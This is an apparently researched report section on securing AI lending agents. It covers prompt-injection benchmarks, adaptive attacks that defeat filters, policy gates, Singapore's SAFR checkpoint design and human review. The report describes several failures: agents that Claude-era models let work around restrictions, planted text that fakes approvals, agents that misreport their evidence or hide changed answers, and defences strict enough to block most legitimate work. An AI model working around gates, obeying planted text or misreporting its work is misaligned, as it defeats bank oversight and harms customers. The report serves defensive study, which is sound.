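*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 31 simulated financial workflows based on real regulatory cases. The agents could change records in working databases, so an attack counted as successful only if it led to a prohibited action or disclosure, not merely a worrying answer. The tests included 856 attacks, using eight techniques on each of 107 weaknesses, and 107 legitimate requests.

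Without extra defences, the average attack success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% against Qwen3-Max. When a weakness counts as broken if any of the eight techniques works, attackers broke 21% of the weaknesses in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on this measure, and 86% in Qwen3-Max. This second measure is more relevant to a bank because real attackers can try again. Lending was among the safer areas, with success rates of 2.7% against both Claude models, perhaps because credit rules leave less room for persuasion than insurance claims do.

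These models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. Only about 12% of the weaknesses involved leaked information, and the attacks came through the user's requests, not through text hidden in documents. FinVault is therefore better evidence about how easily users can talk agents into breaking rules than about data limits.

Yang and colleagues also tested three filters that try to recognise attacks. The best, Llama Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. At 400 renewals a day, that would mean about 120 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 caught only 37% of attacks and flagged 44% of legitimate requests, which is worse than flagging requests at random.

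*FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used FinVault to compare defences on the same underlying model, GPT-4o mini. The paper's own system adds up warning signs over the whole run and sends riskier steps to a stronger checking model. It also shows the agent the warnings so the agent can refuse or ask a person.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
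| LlamaFirewall, with every warning treated as a block | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, with the stronger checker at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |

The two strictest defences stopped nearly all attacks, but they also stopped about four-fifths of the legitimate work the agent would otherwise have approved. FinHarness offers a better compromise, though about one attack in twelve (8.4%) still succeeded. Even without an added defence, the agent approved only 41% of legitimate requests, so it was weak to begin with. Jia and colleagues ran each case once and did not test an attacker who knew their rules.

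*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the planted text, given only whether earlier versions succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on a GPT-4o mini agent close to zero, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, withstood the adaptive ones. PIGuard, a filter, had blocked every fixed attack on that agent, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

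Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the material the agent reads determine what it does. "Extract these twelve figures from the accounts" is therefore a much safer task than "deal with whatever the customer's letter asks for". A bank can give narrower instructions without buying new software.

### What data law requires

Data laws differ in whom they protect, which matters for a business loan.

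**United States.** The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to explain how they share customers' personal information and to let customers refuse some sharing with outside companies. A bank may pass this information to a supplier working on its behalf, but the supplier may use it only for limited purposes. The bank must protect the information and oversee the supplier. The privacy rules cover people who use financial products for personal or household purposes, so they don't cover most of the bakery's business file. They would cover the owner's mortgage records if the agent looked them up.

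**European Union.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people, including sole traders, company owners and guarantors. A bank may collect only the data it needs, use it only for purposes compatible with the original one and keep it no longer than necessary. Sending it to a model provider outside the European Economic Area requires a legal basis for the transfer. The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied that restriction to a credit score on which a lender "draws strongly". Courts might treat a credit memo similarly if officers approve it without scrutiny.

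**Singapore.** Section 47 of the Banking Act forbids banks to disclose customer information except in listed circumstances, and a breach is a crime. The section protects companies as well as individuals, so sending the bakery's file to an outside model provider would probably have to fit one of the exceptions, such as the one for outsourcing. The duty doesn't cover information that nobody can connect to a named customer, so banks have a good reason to mask data before sending it.

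**United Kingdom.** The UK has its own version of the GDPR and a duty of confidentiality that courts have implied into banking contracts since the *Tournier* case of 1924. The duty protects companies as well as individuals. Its exceptions include disclosures that the law compels or the customer consents to.

An international bank would find it simplest to give business customers the protection that Singapore and the UK require, even where privacy law covers only people.

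Guda and colleagues draw on their own deployment to link six threats to legal duties of this kind. The table summarises these links and the weaknesses they acknowledge.

| Threat | Legal concern | Main control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | US lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit | Extract and mask fields; compare the outcome with policy | A false value leads to a result that fits the policy |
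| Unclear identity | Someone must be able to trace the decision and stop the system | Limited tools; a case number on every action | The bank assigns the wrong role |
| Missing records | US reasons for refusal; EU logging duties | Records linked by case number | Nobody logged a relevant event |
| Tool misuse | EU users must follow the system's instructions for use | A list of permitted tools | The agent misuses a permitted tool |
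| Data location | EU limits on transfers abroad | Mask data before it reaches the model | The masking program itself runs abroad |
| No fixed checkpoint | EU oversight duties; guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator | One checkpoint for every tool call | A tool call bypasses the checkpoint |

According to the mapping, an attack can cause a lender to break the law even if nothing is stolen. If planted text changes a figure and the lender refuses the loan as a result, the letter to the applicant gives reasons that don't match the real cause of the decision. The lender may then have broken US credit law.

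The deployment's records are confidential, and no regulator has endorsed the mapping. The mapping relies heavily on the EU's duties for high-risk systems, which apply only from 2 December 2027. Under the GDPR, masked data remains personal data at least for the institution that holds the key, so Guda and colleagues go too far in treating it as no longer personal.

### Whether tight limits make agents useless

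The obvious objection to these limits is that they can prevent an agent from completing its tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict rules of this type have reduced the share of tasks agents complete by up to 30% in a standard test. In the identity-checking system, applications that needed information outside the extracted fields went to human reviewers, who handled about one case in five overall.

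It would be worse for the agent to decide without the missing data. Suppose the bakery's owner has guaranteed a large loan to a second company, and the agent can't see that company's file. It might recommend a higher limit that an officer with full access would have refused. The data limit would then have protected the second company's privacy but led to a bad loan.

A bank can partly address this by making gaps visible. If a system returns "withheld" instead of an empty field, and the bank lists the documents that every renewal requires, a program can send incomplete cases to an officer. This doesn't work for the secret takeover, because the word "withheld" would itself be a hint. Compliance staff have to watch such cases separately, as they already do for human lenders.

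Referrals are also manageable if they are not too common. If one renewal in five goes back to officers, they handle 80 a day. At 8 a day each, that takes 10 officers, compared with 50 if officers handled every renewal. The referred cases are likely to be harder than average, though, and may need more time.

Kolluri and colleagues also reply that earlier tests counted a task as failed if a protected agent needed human approval, but let unprotected agents act without it. In practice, a company would require human approval for an unprotected agent's important actions. Labels reduce the number of approvals because people need to review only the actions that the rules can't clear. Basic labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. An agent that planned its steps around the labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9, and it completed up to 9% more tasks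 without human help than an earlier labelled agent.

Part of the saving comes from asking people to confirm that an email is trustworthy, which takes one confirmation instead of ten approvals if the email contains ten legitimate tasks. But these results come from general office tasks, and the researchers assumed that people would approve every blocked action in a successful run. A credit officer who vouches for a set of accounts takes on much more responsibility than someone who confirms a to-do list.

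The objection is strongest for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which files will matter, and for filters that estimate whether a request looks dangerous. It is weaker for credit renewals, which need much the same documents every time. A bank could start with narrow access and count how often each missing item causes a referral. If 30 of the 80 daily referrals need a related company's accounts, the bank can let the agent read those accounts for firms with a recorded link and keep its other files off limits.

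## Checks between an agent's decision and its execution

Permissions and data limits restrict what the renewal agent can reach, but it may still use a permitted tool at the wrong time. For example, the agent must be able to enter new credit limits, and it could enter one before an officer approves it. To prevent this, the bank has to check the request after the agent makes it and before the lending system carries it out.

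### Instructions, filters and policy gates

Suppose the bank wants to enforce the rule that no credit limit changes without a recorded approval.

The easiest option is for the bank to add an instruction, such as "never change a limit before approval", to the text the model receives at the start of each run. This makes an early change much less likely, but if the model requests one anyway, nothing stops the lending system from carrying it out.

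A filter is a second model that reads the agent's request, and perhaps the documents it is based on, and estimates whether something is wrong. Unlike an instruction, a filter can block the request. But if a customer's letter convinces the agent that the bank has already approved the increase, it may convince the filter too. In the FinVault tests, the best filter missed 39% of attacks.

A policy gate is an ordinary program between the agent and the lending system. When the agent requests a new limit, the gate checks the bank's approval system and refuses the request if it finds no approval. The customer's letter has no effect because the gate never reads it.

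Szpruch and colleagues argue that only a gate of this kind binds the agent. They consider a control binding only if the same facts always produce the same answer, the check finishes within a fixed time, and the language model plays no part in it. They say that instructions and model-based filters create "an illusion of control", and that many firms rely on these without the testing they would give any other model.

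Szpruch and colleagues argue against using models as judges because such a judge assesses whether a text looks reasonable. The agent's own model produces text that looks reasonable, so a fluent mistake can pass. Many banking rules instead require a definite answer, such as whether a firm meets a lending threshold. The researchers add that model-based judges, like programs that measure how similar two texts are, cannot enforce numerical limits and tend to blur the difference between a statement and its negation.

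That last criticism applies more to similarity measures than to the language models of late 2026, which rarely confuse "approved" with "not approved". The argument holds without it, because an attacker can keep rewording a document until the judge makes a mistake, and a judge built on the agent's own model will probably share some of the agent's weaknesses.

Filters are still useful because they can catch things that a gate can't. A good filter might detect that the bakery's memo counts a loan from the owner as sales. Szpruch and colleagues accept model-based judges as a source of warnings, but not as the basis for a binding decision.

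A gate works only if the agent can't get around it, and agents may well try. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, though with minimal real-world impact. The bank therefore has to close every other route to the lending system, such as an old service account that can still upload limits in bulk. The gate also has to use only data from systems the agent can't write to, since otherwise the agent could create its own approval record.

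Suppliers have begun to sell controls that work outside the agent. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia introduced a safety platform that moves the mechanism for stopping an agent deeper into the computing system, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Gives Banks a New Way to Stop AI Agents* (2026). This mechanism is useful in an emergency, but the bank still needs rules about which actions to stop.

### Singapore's SAFR framework

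On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial and technology firms published a design for checks between an agent's decision and its execution, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Eight industry members helped write it, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026). The design is meant to fill the gap between validation before launch and audit after the event.

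SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. The checkpoint works on a structured record, the "governance envelope", which states what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that use this record:

- **Agent identity** matches the proposed action to an agent in the institution's registry, before any other check begins.
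- **The controls repository** is the institution's rulebook. Its rules come from internal policies, regulations, product terms and the mandates that users give.
- **The disposition engine** compares the action with the relevant rules and selects one of four outcomes.
- **The audit log** records every one of these decisions in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The table applies the four outcomes to the credit renewal.

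| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | The agent saves a draft memo on the bakery |
| Deny | The checkpoint rejects the action | The agent asks to change the limit of a firm whose renewal isn't open |
| Escalate | A person reviews the action first | The agent proposes a new limit for the bakery |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | The agent opens the accounts of a related company, which its permissions allow but which it rarely needs |

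Boksic lists five factors that influence the outcome: how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Two requests under the same permission can therefore have different outcomes. The "observe" outcome makes sense for actions the bank can undo, but it offers little protection when the agent sends a letter, because the customer will have received it by the time anyone looks at the flag.

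SAFR's checkpoint is only partly a policy gate in the strict sense. Its generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, produce exact results, but its AI-specific controls, such as checks on the quality of evidence, often rest on probabilities. If the engine lets an action through because a model rated the evidence as good, the bank is relying on a filter for that part of the decision.

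### Native integration or a gateway

An institution can install the checkpoint in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent itself produces a governance record before each action. With a gateway, a separate program intercepts the requests that existing agents send to other systems.

Native integration gives the checkpoint more information. A record for the bakery might state that the agent proposes $60,000 because sales rose by 15%, and list the documents it used. But the agent writes this record, and planted text can lead it to write a false one. The SAFR paper acknowledges that a clever attack could produce a false but internally consistent account, as Boksic notes.

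A gateway reads the actual request, so the agent can't misreport it. It also works with agents that the bank bought from a supplier and can't rebuild. However, the request may contain only "set limit to 60,000", with no reason or evidence, and the gateway misses any request sent by another route.

The bank could combine the two methods by having the agent declare its action and a gateway compare the declaration with the request that follows. If the agent declares that it has read the bakery's tax return but the gateway has no record of such a request, either the declaration is false or the gateway is missing traffic.

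Neither method is cheap to build. Boksic argues that SAFR assumes a bank can already see every request in full, tell callers apart, and recognise unusual behaviour because it knows what normal behaviour looks like. Boksic's company, Treblle, sells software that records such traffic, so it benefits if banks believe this. Still, the point about unusual behaviour is hard to dispute, because a bank that has never measured how often its agent opens related companies' files can't tell when the number has jumped.

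SAFR is an industry model, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations. A bank in Singapore can therefore ignore SAFR without breaching a rule, although MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk still apply to the bank. Some firms have already tried SAFR in payments, wealth management and work with clients. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* argues that SAFR is significant because it adds to older forms of AI governance the question of whether an agent may carry out a specific action under the circumstances at that moment.

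### A run as a sequence of states and actions

Szpruch and colleagues express that question mathematically. They write a run as a sequence that alternates between states and actions:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

The state s_t contains what the bank needs to know at step t to control the next action, such as how sensitive the data is and whether an officer has approved the new limit. The action a_t is what the agent does at that step, such as retrieving a document or releasing a memo. A fixed table of rules, δ, then gives the next state:

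s_(t+1) = δ(s_t, a_t)

If the table has no entry for an action in the current state, the agent can't take that action. The language model can still reason freely within a step, for instance about how to phrase the memo, but it can't give itself new permissions.

A guard is a function that takes the current state and a set of thresholds and returns yes or no:

f: S × Θ → {0, 1}

Here S is the set of possible states, Θ is the set of thresholds, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The guards use five facts about the run:

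- **Alignment**, from 0 to 1, is how well the current task agrees with verified knowledge.
- **Verified** is 1 if something other than the agent has checked the current result, and 0 otherwise.
- **Confidence**, from 0 to 1, is the strength of the evidence from that check.
- **Length** is the number of steps so far.
- **Information** is 1 if the run has brought in new, unverified material.

The system evaluates the guards in a fixed order at every step:

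1. If the run has reached its maximum length, stop.
2. If alignment is too low, retrieve more information.
3. If nobody has verified the result, verify it.
4. If verification is complete but confidence is below the escalation threshold, send the case to a person.
5. If the result is verified and steps remain, continue.
6. If new information has passed verification, the agent may store it.

If none of these applies, the run stops or moves to a fallback state that the bank has defined.

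### Three renewals with the same thresholds

Suppose the bank sets the minimum alignment at 0.80 and the maximum length at 60 tool calls, 50% more than a normal renewal needs. It accepts a result if confidence is at least 0.90 and escalates it if confidence is below 0.70. The thresholds and the cases are invented.

| | Bakery | Building firm | Dental practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls so far | 34 | 36 | 60 |
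| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Verified | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence | 0.96 | 0.55 | None yet |
| Outcome | Passes | Escalates | Stops without a result |

The bakery's renewal passes every check. A separate program has recalculated the debt ratios and matched the figures to the bakery's tax documents. The memo goes to an officer, and the agent can enter the new limit once the approval system has recorded a decision.

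The building firm's accounts show sales of $900,000, but only $620,000 has arrived in its bank account. The check is complete, so the result formally counts as verified, but the evidence for it is weak. Confidence is 0.55, which is below the escalation threshold, so an officer receives the memo and the discrepancy.

The dental practice uploaded a blurred scan of its tax return. Alignment is only 0.60, so the guard sends the agent to look for more information, and the agent finds the same scan again. This repeats until the length check stops the run at 60 calls. If the alignment check came before the length check, the agent would keep looking for a better scan indefinitely.

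Szpruch and colleagues call this last outcome "abstain" and reserve "halt" for a run that finishes normally. They want banks to count abstentions and escalations separately, although a person has to resolve both. An escalated run leaves a draft and a specific doubt about it, while an abandoned run leaves an incomplete trail that takes longer to investigate. A rise in escalations may mean that the model or the data has deteriorated, while a rise in abstentions suggests that the cases have become harder or the step limit is too low.

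A bank would need to revise the list of guards before programming it. A result with a confidence of 0.80 is too high to escalate and too low to accept, and the list lets the run continue. Read literally, the list also never lets the agent store anything, because every run that passes the first four guards meets the condition for continuing. Both problems are easy to fix, for example by escalating everything below 0.90, but a program applies rules exactly as written, so someone has to find such gaps before the agent goes live.

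### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules concern the order of actions. A gate that looks at each request in isolation can't enforce the approval rule, because a request to set the bakery's limit at $60,000 looks the same before and after the officer approves it. The gate has to know what has already happened in the run, and the state provides this. It contains an approval field that starts at 0 and changes to 1 only when the approval system logs a decision. The rule is then:

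if a_t is a write, approved(s_t) must equal 1

A single yes-or-no approval field is not enough for a real renewal. If the officer approves $60,000 and the agent then requests $80,000, the field is still 1. The agent might also revise the memo after the officer has read it. The gate should therefore compare the request with the customer, amount and memo version in the approval record, and the field should return to 0 whenever one of these changes.

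Szpruch and colleagues also want a rule that nothing leaves the bank without sign-off. They suggest banning the agent from writing to any system after it has handled sensitive data. This would be too strict for the credit renewal, because every customer file is sensitive and the agent could never save its memo. The bank could instead let the agent write only to the bakery's folder.

The bank should also record the requests that the gate blocks. A blocked request to change a limit without approval harms no customer, but ten in a day would suggest that something has changed in the model, its instructions or the documents it reads.

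### The credit memo example

Szpruch and colleagues illustrate their design with a company applying for a revolving credit facility, much like the bakery's credit line. The agent retrieves the company's accounts, calculates financial ratios, drafts a credit memo and releases it. They describe five ways this can go wrong if the bank relies on instructions or a model-based judge, then add guards.

| What goes wrong | What the guards do |
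|---|---|
| The agent uses accounts that are 26 months old, although the policy allows no more than 18 | A program checks the date and escalates the case |
| A document from a third party contains a planted sentence saying that the credit committee has approved, and the agent releases the memo | Release requires an authenticated approval record, which text in a document can't create |
| The agent counts earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82 | A calculator recomputes the ratio, and a mismatch escalates the case |
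| The agent treats the remark "approval confirmed verbally" as an approval | Only a logged approval from an authenticated person counts |
| Unauthorised releases slowly become more common over many runs | The table of rules contains no step from an unapproved draft to release |

The coverage ratio compares a company's earnings with the payments it owes on its debts, so the error in the third row would make a fairly weak borrower look able to make those payments comfortably. A model-based judge might well pass the error because 2.82 is a plausible ratio.

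In the version with guards, the run has six states: the start, accounts retrieved, ratios verified, memo drafted, approval logged and memo released. The agent can draft the memo only if verified evidence supports every claim in it. Szpruch and colleagues conclude that the design eliminates whole classes of failure. They present it as an illustration and report no trial, so it provides no evidence of how often the guards would fail in a bank.

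### How much the guards can guarantee

The claim is strongest for approvals, because a program can check exactly whether a valid approval record exists. It can also check dates, amounts, customer numbers and the number of steps exactly. For such facts, a bank can be about as confident in the gate as it is in its other well-tested software.

Alignment and confidence, by contrast, are estimates. Szpruch and colleagues define both as numbers between 0 and 1 but give no formula. Checking a memo's figures against tax documents could yield a reasonable confidence score, but the memo may also say that the bakery has loyal customers and capable management. With 400 memos a day, a language model will usually have to judge whether the evidence supports that claim. The gate then correctly compares the score of 0.93 with the threshold of 0.90, but the score may be wrong.

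Suppose 20 of the day's 400 memos contain a serious mistake, and the scoring method gives 15% of faulty memos a score above the threshold. Three faulty memos a day will then pass, even though the guard is completely deterministic. If the scoring method is a language model, it may also score the same memo 0.88 in the morning and 0.92 in the afternoon, so the guard would block the memo the first time and pass it the second.

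Szpruch and colleagues reply that the bank should break the memo into separate claims and check each by a suitable method. A program can compare a ratio with a limit, look up an exact figure in a protected register, and test a logical claim by formal reasoning. They add that if a control can't take such a form, the bank should treat it as non-binding and account explicitly for the remaining risk. This is a good answer, but it narrows the claim, because the binding controls then cover only what the bank can state exactly.

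Exact checks can also confirm a wrong result if the input is wrong. If the agent has recorded the owner's loan as sales, the calculator will use the same figure and get the same ratio. Comparing the sales with an independent source, as in the building firm's case, is more likely to find the mistake, but this won't always work here because the owner's loan did arrive in the bakery's account.

Some duties, such as a lender's duty to treat customers fairly, are difficult to turn into exact rules. A gate can keep the owner's ethnicity out of the agent's input and make sure that a refusal letter contains reasons, but it can't determine whether a firm's neighbourhood made the memo's assessment of it harsher. Unfair treatment may also be visible only across many customers, as in the simulation by Santander's researchers. The bank therefore has to compare groups of customers, and people have to judge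 whether any difference is justified.

A run can also follow every rule and still end badly. Suppose the agent retrieves recent accounts, calculates the ratios correctly, supports every claim and waits for approval, but the bakery's largest customer closed last week and no rule required the agent to check for that. The state machine enforces the order of the steps but doesn't check whether they were the right steps. Szpruch and colleagues concede that good records don't make a policy well designed, and that people who know the business have to challenge it.

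They also accept that an agent's behaviour can drift without breaking any rule. It may take shorter paths, rely more on a single source or abstain less often. This qualifies their claim about the credit memo that the guards prevent drift. The guards prevent unauthorised releases, but the bank has to monitor runs over time to notice that the agent now opens three supporting documents instead of eight.

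### Delay and upkeep

Exact checks take very little time. A gate that takes 20 milliseconds per tool call adds less than a second to a renewal with 40 calls. A model-based judge that takes five seconds per call adds more than three minutes. That delay is acceptable for a yearly renewal that runs overnight, but not for a card payment while the customer waits at the till.

The longer delays come from cases that the gate sends to people. Suppose the bank raises the escalation threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, and escalations rise from 20 to 60 a day. At 15 minutes each, officers now spend 15 hours a day on them instead of five. The extra work is wasted if nearly all of the additional 40 cases are sound. Szpruch and colleagues warn that badly chosen thresholds can slow the work down without making it safer, so the bank has to keep adjusting them based on what it observes. For example, officers can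 review a sample of cases just above and just below the threshold to see whether the two groups differ.

The bank also has to decide what happens when the gate breaks down. Letting every request through gives an attacker a reason to disable the gate, while blocking every request makes it a single point of failure for the whole process. Szpruch and colleagues want the most dangerous agents to stop in such cases. For the credit renewal, the bank could let the agent keep reading and drafting but hold back limit changes and letters until the gate works again. Missing data causes a milder version of the same problem. If the approval system reports its decisions an hour late, the gate will block changes that an officer has already approved.

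The bank also has to keep the rules up to date. If the credit department shortens the maximum age of accounts from 18 months to 12, somebody has to change the gate on the same day, or it will keep enforcing the old policy. A similar lag occurred in the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe. Under the division of work that Szpruch and colleagues propose, the business that runs the agent suggests each change and repeats the tests, and the independent risk function approves it. With a catalogue of capabilities, the bank can write the rule on the age of accounts once and apply it to every agent that retrieves accounts. This reduces the work, but a mistake in the rule then affects all of those agents.

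These costs are a reason to use strict gates selectively. The renewal agent makes 40 tool calls, but only two or three of them change a limit or send something to a customer. A small bank could put strict gates on those few calls and cap the length of each run. It could rely on filters and the officer's reading to check the memo's quality, because exact rules for that would take a lot of work to write and would still miss many of the mistakes.

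## Human approval and separation of duties in a process run by agents

A policy gate can hold a new credit limit until an officer approves it, but it can't ensure that the officer reads the memo. Officers who share 400 renewals a day may approve most of them out of habit, and the log will look the same as if they had studied each one. The bank therefore has to choose which actions need careful human review and check that officers are doing it.

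### Three forms of oversight and what they cost

Under approval before each action, the agent waits for a person's consent. Under approval by exception, it proceeds alone unless a rule or a failed check sends the case to a person. Under supervision after the fact, the agent finishes its work, and people review a sample and can correct mistakes or stop the agent. The table applies these three arrangements to the credit renewal and adds a row for a bank that approves each finished renewal instead of each tool call.

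| Arrangement | Review time per day | What nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 16,000 tool calls, 30 seconds each | 133 hours | Nothing, in theory |
| Approve all 400 renewals, 12 minutes each | 80 hours | Most of the tool calls behind each memo |
| Approve by exception: 5% of renewals, 15 minutes each | 5 hours | 380 renewals, with 15,200 tool calls |
| Review a random 5% afterwards, 15 minutes each | 5 hours | 380 renewals, with 15,200 tool calls |

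Approving every tool call would take about 17 full-time reviewers, each ruling on 960 requests a day at 30 seconds per request. Cost alone doesn't rule this out, because the renewals would otherwise take 50 officers. But a reviewer could read each request in that time and still be unable to open the tax return behind it, and nearly all of the requests are only to read a file.

Approval by exception is about 27 times cheaper, but it works only if the faulty renewals are among the 20 that reach an officer. Suppose 12 of the day's 400 renewals contain a serious mistake and the escalation rules catch eight of them. The other four go through, and at that rate about 1,000 would go through each year.

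Mistakes that go through are likely to look normal. Professional auditors who reviewed agents' work for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that the agents were reluctant to leave items open. Some agents also read only the most obvious document and concluded that the details they needed did not exist, when a fuller record contained them. An agent that closes a question it should have left open raises no exception, so a bank shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own uncertainty.

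Checking a random sample of the 380 unescalated renewals would reveal some of these mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rough rule for when to keep checking: a check is worth its cost as long as the error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by the cost of a missed error. If a check takes 15 minutes of an officer's time, costing $15, and a missed error costs $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.3%. As with tests before launch, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 consecutive checks with no errors. At 20 checks a day, that is 50 working days, and the count should start again if the supplier updates the model.

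### What makes an approval a control

An approval is a control only if the reviewer would probably reject a bad request. To do this, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a reviewer needs a clear role, competence, the authority to override, and the right information when making the decision.

The officer must see the exact change the agent requests, the accounts and bank deposits behind the sales figure, and a list of required documents that the agent didn't open. A summary written by the agent is not enough, because it will probably repeat any mistake the agent made. The officer must also know the lending policy, understand small firms well enough to question a sudden rise in sales, and have practised reviewing memos with known errors.

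Finally, the officer must be able to stop the change before it takes effect, without being penalised for it. An officer with a target of 40 approvals a day is formally allowed to reject a memo but has a strong reason not to. If the agent has already raised the limit, the officer is supervising after the fact, however the button is labelled.

More information can also make reviewers less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of AI help with no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments together were significantly less accurate than people who worked unaided. Those who saw only its overall judgment did not do significantly worse. A well-argued credit memo gives an officer all three, which is riskier than giving only the judgment.

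The bank could instead show the officer the accounts first, ask for a provisional limit, and only then reveal the memo. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this as a known remedy, along with requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. Simple prompts to think harder are less dependable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who checked AI-written plans missed errors least often when a prompt directed them to the plan's assumptions, and most often when it asked "what if" questions.

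The bank can measure whether its approvals work. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. The bank could mix 40 memos with planted mistakes into a month's renewals and block those memos from taking effect. If officers catch 30, the true detection rate for such mistakes is probably between 60% and 86%. Few banks would accept a fraud filter without a measured detection rate, and they have no good reason to exempt approval steps from that requirement.

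### Experiments on people who review AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses something the system failed to flag, and commission errors, in which a person gives up a correct judgment because the system disagrees. Recent evidence suggests that reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice.

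The largest study with bankers is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's research centre. The 1,411 participants were professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose which of two applicants should receive a loan of 100 points. The applicants were real people who had earlier decided in a laboratory game how much of such a loan to repay. Some bankers had no AI, some had a "generic" AI trained for accuracy, which favoured men and Germans, and some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

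Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They followed the fair AI no more often than the biased one. Bankers earned an average repayment of 109 points without AI and 110 with the generic AI. They would have earned 120 if they had always followed the generic AI's advice.

The generic AI shifted decisions against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but participants' own preferences still affected their choices. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The loans were small and artificial, and bankers might weigh advice more carefully with a full file and a real borrower. Still, the result seriously challenges the assumption that a person's override improves a decision.

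Other studies do find reviewers becoming more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people in the same projects declined over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so it can't establish whether reviewers became lazier or learned from experience, though the drop in comments makes laziness more plausible.

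In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), AI help made people reviewing debt-collection cases more accurate on most of the seven legal requirements they checked, by up to about ten percentage points. They tended to rely on the AI too much when it was wrong, but the effect was small.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all of the four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies with experts and realistic tasks. Experienced credit officers may therefore show less bias than typical test subjects, at least when they have enough time.

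*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can review, approval becomes a reflex, and reviewers gradually lose the skills they need. This can go on for a long time before a visible failure. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), sending every action to a reviewer was less safe than sending fewer, because the reviewer tired and let dangerous actions through. The simulation assumed that reviewers tire, so it doesn't show how many approvals real people can handle, but it does show why extra approvals can do harm.

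### Whether one agent can check another

A bank might replace the officer with a second agent because an agent doesn't tire. The value of that check depends on whether the two agents fail on the same files. Suppose the drafting agent makes serious mistakes in 20 memos a day. If the checker's errors are independent and it misses 10% of these memos, two get through. If half of the mistakes come from a weakness that both agents share, the checker misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, so 11 get through.

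A shared model is the most obvious source of such weaknesses, because a second copy tends to accept the first copy's mistakes. Using another supplier's model removes only some of these weaknesses.

Two agents can miss the same error when they read the same false data, even if their models are very different. If a false tax document is in the folder that both agents read, the checker will confirm that the memo matches it. A checker may also abandon a correct answer when a tool returns a false one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) tested agents for this kind of commission error and found that their written reasoning did not disclose that they had changed their answers, so the bank can't rely on the checker's explanation to reveal the problem.

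Shared instructions are easy to overlook. If both agents work from a policy document that still allows accounts up to 18 months old, both will accept accounts that the new policy forbids. An employee who can edit both agents' instructions can also undermine separation of duties by in effect initiating and approving the same loan, even if the drafter and checker have separate logins. The two agents therefore need different owners as well as different identities.

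*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a system that collects research on human-AI collaboration, uses an audit agent from a different model family than the agents it checks. The auditor agreed with 90% of decisions at the screening stage and 83% at the full review, where the disagreements arose because it couldn't open the complete papers. Agreement rates are a poor measure of quality, since two agents can agree on a mistake or disagree because one lacks access to the evidence.

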